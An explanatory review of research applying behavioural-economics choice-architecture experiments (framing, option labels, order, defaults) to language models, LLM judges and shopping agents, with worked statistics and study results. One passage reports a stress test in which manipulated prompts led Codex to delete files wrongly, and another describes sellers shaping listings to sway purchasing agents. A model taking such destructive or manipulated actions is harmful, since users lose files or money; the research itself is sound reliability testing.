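# Testing Language Models with Choice-Architecture Experiments from Behavioural Economics

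## What is choice architecture, and how is it tested on a language model?

Choice architecture is the way a set of options is presented. It includes the options' names and order, the wording of their outcomes, and which option takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Behavioural economists, who study how people actually decide, have shown in decades of experiments that these details affect what people choose. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. More recently they have tested agents, which are models with tools to act for a user, for example by searching an online shop and buying something.

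The term "choice architecture" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) summarises their idea of a nudge as a part of the choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge, whereas banning unhealthy food removes an option and taxing it alters incentives.

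In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued that redescribing the options should not reverse a preference, just as moving to a different spot should not change which of two mountains looks taller. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they called this the principle of invariance, under which equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Two descriptions are equivalent if the chooser would, on reflection, agree that they describe the same problem. Theorists had already given up some other axioms of rational choice in the face of counterexamples, but they all kept invariance, mostly without stating it.

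People nevertheless violate invariance. In one experiment reported by Tversky and Kahneman, some respondents saw survival statistics for two lung cancer treatments, while others saw the same statistics expressed as deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. Violating invariance can also cost people money. When respondents made two choices involving gambles at the same time, 73% picked a pair that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another available pair gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the experimenters presented the combined amounts, everyone chose the better pair.

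Invariance makes these experiments usable on a model. Most choices have no right answer to mark against, but a model that answers two equivalent prompts differently is inconsistent, whichever answer is better. Some nudges don't test invariance, though, because they add information. One example is a letter comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. A household that responds to the letter has learned something, so it has not violated invariance.

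The manipulations in the literature on models are these:

- A label effect is a shift in choice caused by the name or identifier attached to an option, such as "A" or "1" or a brand.
- A position effect is a shift caused by where an option appears in the list. Experimenters deal with it by counterbalancing, which means showing every option in every position.
- A framing effect comes from describing the same outcomes differently, as in the cancer example.
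- A default is an option that takes effect, or appears as selected, unless the chooser changes it. Automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, to take the standard case, raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%.
- Justification comes in two forms. A justification cue is a reason for one choice that the experimenter puts in the prompt; a justification requirement is an instruction to give reasons, before or after choosing.
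- Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a choice to someone who may reward or punish it.

### How large are the effects in people?

Studies that pool many nudge experiments are a poor guide to whether people shift their choices as much as a model does.

The best-known pooled estimate of how well nudges work comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021). It measures effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the nudged and un-nudged groups divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.45 in the first version and 0.43 in the corrected one, which covered 447 effects. By convention, that is small to medium. Effects varied widely. The first version estimated a range of −0.48 to 1.39 for a new intervention, and that about 15% of nudges backfire.

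Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several models of this bias, and found that most of the effect disappeared.

| Type of nudge | Average *d*, uncorrected | Average *d*, corrected (95% interval) |
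| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information (e.g. simpler wording, social comparison) | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure (e.g. defaults, order) | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance (e.g. reminders, commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The row for structure matters most here because it holds the manipulations that researchers most often use on language models. The evidence for structure is undecided, whereas for information and assistance the data favour an average of zero. A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), used a different correction and arrived at about −0.01.

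Maier and colleagues acknowledge that many nudges could work even if the average effect is zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further and challenges the correction methods' assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive, and they cluster near zero with a long tail to the right. A symmetric curve can fit that shape only if a whole left half of negative results went unpublished. But the data would look the same if few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

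That critique also reports that the average among positive true effects is still 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the correction. I'd put less weight on this number, because in any bell curve centred on zero, the average of the positive half grows with the spread. The figure is therefore good evidence that nudges differ from one another, but weak evidence that they tend to work as intended.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The 126 included every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units", the teams that test nudges for governments. The academic trials raised take-up of the target behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, while the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4 points, which is still clearly above zero. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made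 worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences in the nudges explain most of the rest.

Estimated effects also shrink in broader syntheses. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of behavioural interventions, including incentives, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 nudge meta-analyses in which the effect fell from 0.27 to roughly zero after correcting for small studies.

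None of these averages can serve as the human baseline for a test on a model. They mix cafeteria layouts with tax letters, and the blog Data Colada objects to averaging such different things at all. A resident also may never open the government's letter, while a model processes every word of its prompt, so a 20-point shift in a model and a 1.4-point shift in the field are weak evidence about which is more suggestible. The useful baseline is the size of the same effect in people given the same materials. For the cancer question, that is 26 points, and this figure applies only to that question.

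### One trial, step by step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text it receives), it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

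Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

At a temperature of 1, the software samples each token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token more strongly, and at 0, by convention, the software always chooses it.

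Now suppose a company wants to know whether its travel assistant responds to preselection. All the numbers that follow are invented.

In the control prompt, the model has to choose between two hotels and reply with a single letter. Hotel A costs €120 a night and is ten minutes from the venue, while hotel B costs €140 and is next door. The treatment prompt is identical except that the words "currently selected" follow hotel B, so that the experimenter can tell what caused any difference in the answers. The experimenter sends each prompt 200 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

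In the control condition the model picks hotel B 84 times, or 42%. In the treatment condition it picks B 118 times, or 59%. The effect is the difference in choice shares, 17 percentage points. With 200 runs per condition, the 95% interval is roughly 7 to 27 points, accounting only for sampling noise, so the shift is probably real for this pair of prompts. A careful experimenter would also preselect hotel A and swap the order of the hotels.

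Since the answer is one token, the experimenter can skip the 400 runs and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, if the developer exposes them. This works badly when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning it generated in that run.

Temperature changes the size of the effect. With two options, halving the temperature squares the odds, so at 0.5 the same assistant would go from choosing B 34% of the time to 67%, a shift of 33 points instead of 17. At 0, it would go from never choosing B to always choosing it. If the preselection had raised B's share at temperature 1 only from 42% to 49%, a test at temperature 0 would have found no effect, because the assistant would always choose A with or without the preselection.

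Published studies use different temperatures. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published papers and found three that set the temperature at 0, five at 1 and one at 0.7. Two others tried several values and found no significant difference, as would be expected where a model already puts nearly all its probability on one option. Leaving each model at its default doesn't hold temperature constant across models, because the defaults for the four models that Wang and colleagues tested were 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

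Invalid answers and the answer format can also change the result. Models sometimes refuse to answer, or give an explanation without making a choice. If they do so more often under one prompt than the other, dropping those runs distorts the comparison, yet only four of the twelve papers reported how many invalid answers they had. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice, the outputs of all four models changed significantly in about half of the economic games they ran. The format is therefore part of the choice architecture and has to stay the same in both conditions.

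### What a shift is good for

Researchers run these trials for three purposes, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

The first is to find decisions that shouldn't be relied on. For this, the company only needs to know that two words on a booking page cost it €20 a night in some share of bookings. It doesn't need to know why the model does this or whether people would do the same.

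The second purpose is to simulate people, for instance to try out a survey or a web page before paying human participants. Here a shift is welcome if it matches the human one. If the choices of travellers shown the same two pages also shift by 17 points, the model has passed on this item, and the result is useful to the market researcher even though it worried the company. If the travellers' choices shift by 3 points, the simulation fails, and the company still has the same problem.

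Matching people on one statistic is also a weak test. Wang and colleagues scored how consistent a series of budget choices was, with 1 meaning perfectly consistent with maximising some goal. On choices about risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, above the human participants. Both still passed a statistical Turing test, in which a score drawn from the model had to look at least as human as one drawn from a person in more than half of the comparisons. High scores are common among people, so a model that nearly always scores high looks human each time. But it does not reproduce the spread of scores in a human population, which someone simulating a market would need.

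The third purpose is to infer how a model reasons. The hotel result is least useful for this because several explanations predict a shift in the same direction. A model might favour the preselected hotel because it treats the mark as a hint about what the user wants, or because it has learned that text about a "selected" item tends to continue with that item. If the test used a famous experiment instead of the hotels, the model might also be repeating published results from its training data, a problem known as contamination.

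Testing a model's reliability and using it to simulate people can be very different purposes, as an early study, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022), shows. Inspired by the framing effect, Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Before each programming problem they placed an unrelated function ending in a line that marked the code as unfinished. Codex's success rate fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and it copied the irrelevant line into 91.7% of its answers. This is an excellent finding about reliability, and the same approach led them to prompts on which Codex wrongly deleted files. But the result is worthless as a simulation of people, since no programmer would respond that way. Jones and Steinhardt did not claim to know the mechanism. They borrowed their method from Tversky and Kahneman, who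 had also worked without seeing inside the minds they studied.

### From GPT-3 to shopping agents

Jones and Steinhardt also tested GPT-3, the general-purpose model that preceded ChatGPT. Its estimates shifted towards numbers mentioned earlier in the prompt, and its answers changed with the framing of the question. Much of the work that followed in 2023 similarly tested one or a few classic biases, with a few prompts for each. Using so few prompts makes it hard to tell a general tendency from a quirk of one question.

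In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ranked 188 cognitive biases by how often the management literature discusses them and kept 30 that they could test on a model. They wrote a control and a treatment template for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in each pair of templates five times for each of 200 invented management situations, producing 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of the tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. They then ran the whole set on 20 models from eight developers.

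One example is a test of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. A marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide what share of a budget should go to promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Before that decision, the treatment prompt adds a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model reasons freely about each prompt in a separate conversation, and a second prompt then extracts the option it chose.

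Instead of comparing choice shares, Malberg and colleagues score each pair of answers:

*m* = *k* · (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|) / max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the distances of the control and treatment answers from a reference value, *k* is a scaling constant, and the score runs from −1 to 1. For example, if the reference value is 87 and *k* is 1, a model that moves from 30% to 60% gets (57 − 27) / 57, or 0.53, while a model that moves from 80% to 90% gets (7 − 3) / 7, or 0.57. The smaller move gets the higher score because the formula measures the proportion of the distance closed. This puts 30 different biases on one scale, but the scores aren't percentage points and can't be compared with human effects measured in other units.

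Malberg and colleagues found evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models. This shows that presentation effects in models are widespread and not confined to a few well-known puzzles. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because a bias counts as present even if only a few of the 20 show it. The models are also now two years old.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers shifted their attention from questionnaires to agents that make purchases and other decisions in realistic settings. Experiments by Cherep and colleagues, which Frey and Ethayarajh cite, suggest that such agents respond more strongly than people do to choice architecture designed for people. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs that sellers are already adapting to these agents. In more than six million product listings on Etsy, they measured how much the text helps predict whether a model would select the product.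 This measure rose significantly after the release of ChatGPT, by over 40% of the maximum possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change in what the listings offered them. The data are observational, and the sellers may simply have been copying listings that sold well.

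## Do the names given to options change what a model picks?

Language models often favour some names over others, even when told that the names mean nothing. How much this affects their choices depends on the kind of name.

An arbitrary identifier such as ZK or RV carries no information about the option behind it, so it is plainly irrelevant to the choice. A label like A1 is less clear-cut. People tend to number things in order of importance, so a chooser who knows nothing else has a weak reason to take A1 over A4. A word like "risky" normally describes the option, and avoiding an option with that name is usually sensible. An experimenter can tell the model to ignore these meanings, but then the experiment partly measures whether the model follows that instruction. (In other experiments the label names the author of an answer that the model has to grade, or is simply "yes" or "no".)

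### Choosing between bare names

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) tested all three kinds of label on 59 versions of models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere and xAI. They typically gave the model four options, such as blue, yellow, red and green, and told it to pick exactly one. They also told it that the labels were arbitrary and did not encode order, quality, risk or anything else. In other prompts, they had the model explain its pick or rank all four labels, in which case they counted the top-ranked label as its choice.

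Satla and Nagaraj used ten sets of labels. For each combination of model version, task and label set, they sent 50 requests, changing the order of the labels between requests. They kept a combination only if at least 40 of the 50 replies were usable, which left 1,053 of the 1,770 planned. They then tested whether the four labels' counts differed from an even split by more than chance would explain, correcting for the number of tests.

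Choices were uneven in 743 of the 1,053 tests, or 71%. The share was 55% for arbitrary identifiers (199 of 363), 79% for labels that imply an order (245 of 309) and 78% for familiar words (299 of 381). So choices were uneven more often when the labels had some meaning, despite the warning, but they were also uneven in more than half of the tests with meaningless labels.

In some cases, a model chose the same name almost every time. Llama 3.1 405B chose A1 in all 50 replies to one prompt. GPT-5.5 chose "stable" in 44 of 50 replies, while Command R Plus chose "risky" in 47 of 49, so a preference for caution can't explain both results. In four explanations that Satla and Nagaraj inspected, Command R treated A1's low number as a sign of higher priority, even though the prompt had ruled that out.

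The 71% is a share of tests, not models, and some models hardly contribute to it. OpenAI's o1 gave two usable replies to 2,250 requests and GPT-5 gave 11, so the result provides almost no evidence about either model. Newer releases such as GPT-5.6 answered reliably. On the sets of labels where Satla and Nagaraj could compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5's choices were more even, though comparing two releases can't show why.

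### How uneven is uneven?

Counting uneven tests doesn't tell us how lopsided the choices were. For that, Satla and Nagaraj use total variation distance, which for four labels is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − ¼|,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of replies that chose label *i*. It equals the share of replies that would have to switch to another label to make the split even. The minimum is 0, and with four labels the maximum is 0.75, when every reply names the same one.

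One Cohere Command model chose between the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT. Of its 48 usable replies, 47 named RV and one named MP. An even split would give each label 12 replies, so 35 would have to move away from RV, which makes the distance from an even split 35/48, or 0.73. A Cohere ranking test with counts of 12, 20, 6 and 9 only just qualified as uneven, with a distance of 0.18. The average distance over all the tests was 0.33, with the most popular label taking 54% of the replies. Rolling a fair four-sided die 50 times would give an average distance of about 0.10 by chance.

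A large distance can result from a slight preference. Satla and Nagaraj requested a temperature of 0, so a model that gave RV a probability of 28% and each of the other labels 24% would choose RV every time. The distance measures how concentrated the replies are, which is what a user would see.

### Telling a label from a position

Grok 3 received the same four labels as the Cohere model, also in changing orders. Counting each model's replies by label and then by position shows that the two models chose in quite different ways.

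| | Cohere Command | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable replies | 48 | 50 |
| Times it chose ZK, MP, RV, QT | 0, 1, 47, 0 | 9, 16, 11, 14 |
| Times it chose 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th place | 10, 15, 13, 10 | 50, 0, 0, 0 |
| Distance from even, by label | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Distance from even, by position | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The Cohere model chose RV wherever it appeared in the list, while Grok 3 chose whichever option came first. If every prompt had listed RV first, both models would have chosen it nearly every time, and a label effect would have looked the same as a position effect. Changing the order separates the two effects because a model can then no longer pick the same label and the same position every time.

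Position effects were also common across the other models, but they did not all favour the first option. The first option's share differed from a quarter in 477 of the 711 tests where Satla and Nagaraj could check. It was higher in 266 of these and lower in 211.

The most common labels in experiments, A and B, also affect what models pick. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in repeated two-player games, models gave too much probability to the action called A. This bias stayed with A when the researchers reversed the order of the actions, so they attributed it to the letter rather than to being listed first.

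### A preference, not an error

These uneven choices aren't mistakes, because the prompt allows any of the four labels and doesn't ask the model to choose at random. Someone indifferent between the four options is equally well off taking the first one, taking the one called RV, or rolling a die. An even split is only a baseline for measuring how concentrated the choices are.

A preference for a label becomes an error if it overrides a reason to choose something else. When Satla and Nagaraj attached a score to each option and asked for the highest, the 24 versions with enough usable replies chose correctly 93% of the time on average. So label preferences mostly did not determine the choice once the options differed. In their separate tests on questions with correct answers, a model's unevenness did not clearly predict how often relabelling changed its answers.

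A preference that is harmless in a single choice can have consequences when a model makes the same choice many times. For example, a purchasing agent that breaks every tie by the supplier's code would send all its business to one of several equally good suppliers.

The names given to options can also mislead researchers. In a study by Takemoto, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to decide who dies. Takemoto called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and reported that most of the models, like most people, would spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined the study in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found that changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the decisions.

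Oh and Demberg also found that the kinds of victim were unevenly distributed between the two labels. If elderly people die in Case 1 more often than in Case 2, a model that tends to pick "Case 1" will appear to have a preference about the elderly. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several of the moral dimensions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by labels, but the flaw was in the test's design and would distort results from any model with a label preference.

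### Renamed games

Names with a meaning are harder to interpret. The best-known human example uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 20 points if they cooperate and 8 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 28 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

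In 2004 the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The players were American college students in one experiment and Israeli pilots in another. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most of them earned fewer points. People asked to predict the effect had expected a much smaller one.

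The payoffs were the same under both names, but the players may still have been consistent, because a name can hint at what the other player will do. Someone who is willing to cooperate with a cooperator but doesn't want to be exploited has good reason to be warier in a game called the Wall Street Game.

Models respond to this kind of wording too. In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten rounds against each other with the payoffs above, with 200 pairs in each condition. The instructions described the other player neutrally, as someone who shared an enemy with the player, or as a competitor. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and descriptions.

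| Share of cooperative choices | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The competition framing reduced cooperation by 17 points among people, 20 in GPT-3.5 and 58 in GPT-4. The comparison is rough because people played once, while the models' figures are averages over ten rounds. One defection can provoke another over ten rounds, so part of GPT-4's large drop may be a reaction to earlier defections rather than a direct effect of the wording. The joint-enemy framing also made the models less cooperative, but it had no significant effect on people.

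When Engel and colleagues paired a model with a person, the description mattered less, and the joint-enemy description now produced the most cooperation. The model's response to a name depended on who the other player was, which makes it harder to predict how a model will respond to a name in general.

A later analysis, *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by 31 points. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it adds little independent evidence because it is based on reconstructed results of published work, not new experiments.

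### Renamed actions

The name of a game applies to the whole situation, not to the individual options. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing option names, because it also renames the two actions. Four open models each played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The researchers disguised the game in stages. They removed its name, then rescaled the payoffs without changing which action was better, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

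| Rate of cooperation | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models nearly always cooperated when an action was called "Cooperate". When the actions had shapes for names, these models cooperated about half the time or less, and the rate varied a lot between runs. The smallest model nearly always defected when the prompt named the game, but often cooperated when the same payoffs appeared as an unnamed task, so its apparently shrewd play depended on recognising the prisoner's dilemma.

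Neutral names mostly didn't make the models attend to the payoffs. The researchers generated 48 new games with Circle and Square as the actions and checked whether play came close to an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching alone. Qwen 72B's play did so in 42% of the games and Llama 70B's in none. Much of the larger models' consistency had therefore come from the word "Cooperate", and they had no reliable strategy without it.

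People also cooperate more when the actions in a prisoner's dilemma are labelled "cooperate" and "defect" than when they aren't. The names therefore shift the larger models in the same direction as people, although the models' near-total cooperation under one pair of names is more extreme than what people usually do.

Loaded names don't always matter. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models share a resource, and a "king" who moves last can take as much as it likes of what the "peasants" have left. Replacing these titles with "Agent D" and "Agent A" made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the resource within about one round, with the last player taking 98% of it, and GPT-4o still sustained it for all 12 rounds. This is good evidence that the titles didn't cause the main result, but with five runs per model, the test could have missed a modest effect. The titles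 also name the players rather than the options, so this result doesn't contradict the one for Circle and Square.

### When a new name makes a new option

Rewording an option can also change what it is. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models to allocate a kidney between two patients who had the same prospects of recovery and differed only in that patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or use drugs. The choices were patient A, patient B or "decide randomly". In an earlier study, 68% of people gave the kidney to patient A. The models chose "decide randomly" in 83% of trials.

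Hosseini and colleagues tested whether this depended on the phrase "decide randomly" by rewording only the third option for five of the models. The models chose it in 79% of trials with the original wording, 78% with "leave it to chance", 74% with "flip a coin" and 59% with "decline to choose". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it every time under all four wordings, so the shifts come from the other three models. Llama 3.3 70B was the most sensitive to the wording.

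The first three wordings all describe a draw in which each patient has an equal chance. The largest difference among them is about six points, and that is the label effect. "Decline to choose" is a different option because it leaves open who gets the kidney. Someone else might decide, or the kidney might go to waste. A model that accepts a lottery but won't decline to choose is responding to a real difference, so the 20-point drop doesn't violate invariance.

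The models still declined in 59% of trials. Hosseini and colleagues argue that this is because the models are committed to giving both patients an equal chance, and the models do usually cite fairness in their written reasoning. But declining doesn't give either patient an equal chance, and the researchers collected that reasoning only under the wording "decide randomly". A reluctance to name either patient would explain the result at least as well. The third option was also always listed last, so a preference for the last item could have contributed.

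Asking each question in a separate conversation changed the models' choices more than rewording the lottery did. In the main experiment, the models answered a series of questions about responsibility and fairness in one conversation. When Hosseini and colleagues put each question in a new conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%.

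## Does the order of the options or answers change the choice?

The order of the options can change the choice even when every option keeps its name. Survey researchers have studied this in people for decades, and they distinguish primacy effects, which make an option more popular when it comes early in a list, from recency effects, which make it more popular when it comes late.

### Lists people see and lists people hear

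When people read a list, they tend to choose early options more often. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, used an experiment in the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed respondents a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About two thirds saw the standard order and the rest saw the reverse. Good manners came first on the standard card, and 26.4% of respondents chose it. When it came last, 10.1% did. The share choosing honesty fell from 65.7% when it was third to 48.4% when it was eleventh.

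When people hear the options read aloud, they tend to choose later ones more often. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, each with two options that interviewers read out in either order. There were significant recency effects in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%. On average, an option's share was only 2.2 percentage points higher when it came last than when it came first.

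The usual explanations involve effort and memory. Many people settle for the first acceptable answer instead of comparing all the answers. When the answers are printed on a card, people start at the top and are still thinking about the earlier items when they reach the bottom. On the telephone, they hear the second answer before they have finished thinking about the first, while the last is followed by a pause and is freshest in memory. In line with the effort explanation, Krosnick and Alwin found a stronger primacy effect among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, and Holbrook and colleagues found larger effects for questions that were harder to understand.

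Neither explanation carries over directly to a language model. The model receives the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so no interviewer interrupts it and it doesn't have to remember an option that is no longer there. Ignoring the end of a list also saves no effort, because the software processes every token anyway. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the difference between lists people see and lists they hear does not transfer directly to models that process text.

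Order can still affect a model in other ways. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the first option can influence how the model represents the second, but not the reverse. A model may also have learned to favour certain positions from lists in its training data. A model that writes out its reasoning could stop at the first acceptable option, much as a person does. These possibilities need testing, and we can't predict from the human results which end of the list a given model will favour.

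### Position effects in model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to the same question is better. The best-known flaw of these judges is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, and it has shrunk a lot. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge received 439 questions with two answers apiece, in both orders, and instructions to ignore the order.

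A judge can also change its verdict by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt a second time. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. If 25 of 100 verdicts change after the swap and 4 change on repetition, the difference is 21 percentage points.

The excess was 37 and 21 per 100 verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6 for any of the 2026 models. Since all seven judges received the same prompts, this is good evidence of a real improvement. Swapping the answers also changes which one is labelled "Assistant A", so the measure combines position effects with any preference for a letter.

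But the improvement doesn't extend to every new model. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which makes them much cheaper as judges. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24. One of them, Perplexity Decider, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly reacted to order when used as an ordinary judge. The difference could be due to the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation, but the experiment can't separate these.

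The probabilities do indicate which verdicts are likely to flip. Across most of the study's tests, which covered order and other irrelevant cues, a typed decision model flipped 30% of the verdicts it gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This may help explain why Satla and Nagaraj found so many position effects in choices between bare labels, such as Grok 3 always taking the first one. A model has no reason to prefer one bare label over another, whereas one of two answers is usually better.

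### Making a choice independent of order

With two options, asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the position effect, because each option appears once in each position. This doubles the number of queries. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged over both orders with the typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Twenty options have more than two quintillion possible orders, too many to test. A common shortcut is to rotate the list, which takes 20 listings and puts every option in every position once. But the average still depends on the starting order. Rotating *abc* gives *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, while rotating *acb* gives *acb*, *cba* and *bac*, so *a* is followed by *b* in the first set and by *c* in the second.

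Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, propose a method called Runoff that avoids this problem:

1. Ask the model about each option alone, as a yes/no question. The score is log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no), and the scores of all the options are then converted into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. Shortlist the top options, taking at least three and continuing until they hold 99% of the probability.
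3. Rank the shortlist by score, show the model every rotation of that ranking, and average the log-probabilities.

None of these steps uses the original order, so shuffling the options can't change the result, provided the model always gives the same response to identical requests.

With *K* options and a shortlist of *m*, the model processes *K* + *m*² options, whereas rotating the full list requires *K*². For 20 options and a shortlist of four, that is 36 instead of 400, though listing the options once requires only 20.

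The researchers tested Runoff on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, with five sets of questions. Shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the answers when the options were listed once, 9.3% after full rotation and none with Runoff. On one set with 20 options, Runoff took 77 milliseconds per question on Qwen3-8B, while full rotation took 308. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower than rotation.

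Runoff is somewhat less accurate than full rotation on questions that require reasoning, because the shortlist sometimes leaves out the correct answer. On a hard academic test, Gemma's accuracy was 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with full rotation. Runoff also can't remove other biases, such as a preference for certain option names.

One of the study's side experiments suggests that position effects involve more than a bias toward the first or last option. For questions with 20 options, the researchers kept each model's three leading candidates in place and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, almost as many as shuffling all 20 did (17.8%). So the order of options the model was very unlikely to choose still affected its answer.

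Order effects matter for agents because the order of their options may not be deliberate. It can come from the layout of a web page, the order in which a programmer listed the agent's tools, or an online shop's product ranking.

### The yes-no bias

A yes/no question also presents its answers in an order, but those answers are words with strong associations. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. In one version, the question is whether you leave the call to help. In another, it is whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, since you either leave or stay.

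The example illustrates a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite. Rewording a question could therefore reverse a model's advice. The wording also influenced people somewhat, but they didn't lean towards "no".

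The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This omission bias is easy to confuse with the yes-no bias, because when a question asks whether to act, answering "no" also means doing nothing. In a second experiment, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and compared the models with 474 new participants. The models still showed both biases, and showed them again in everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

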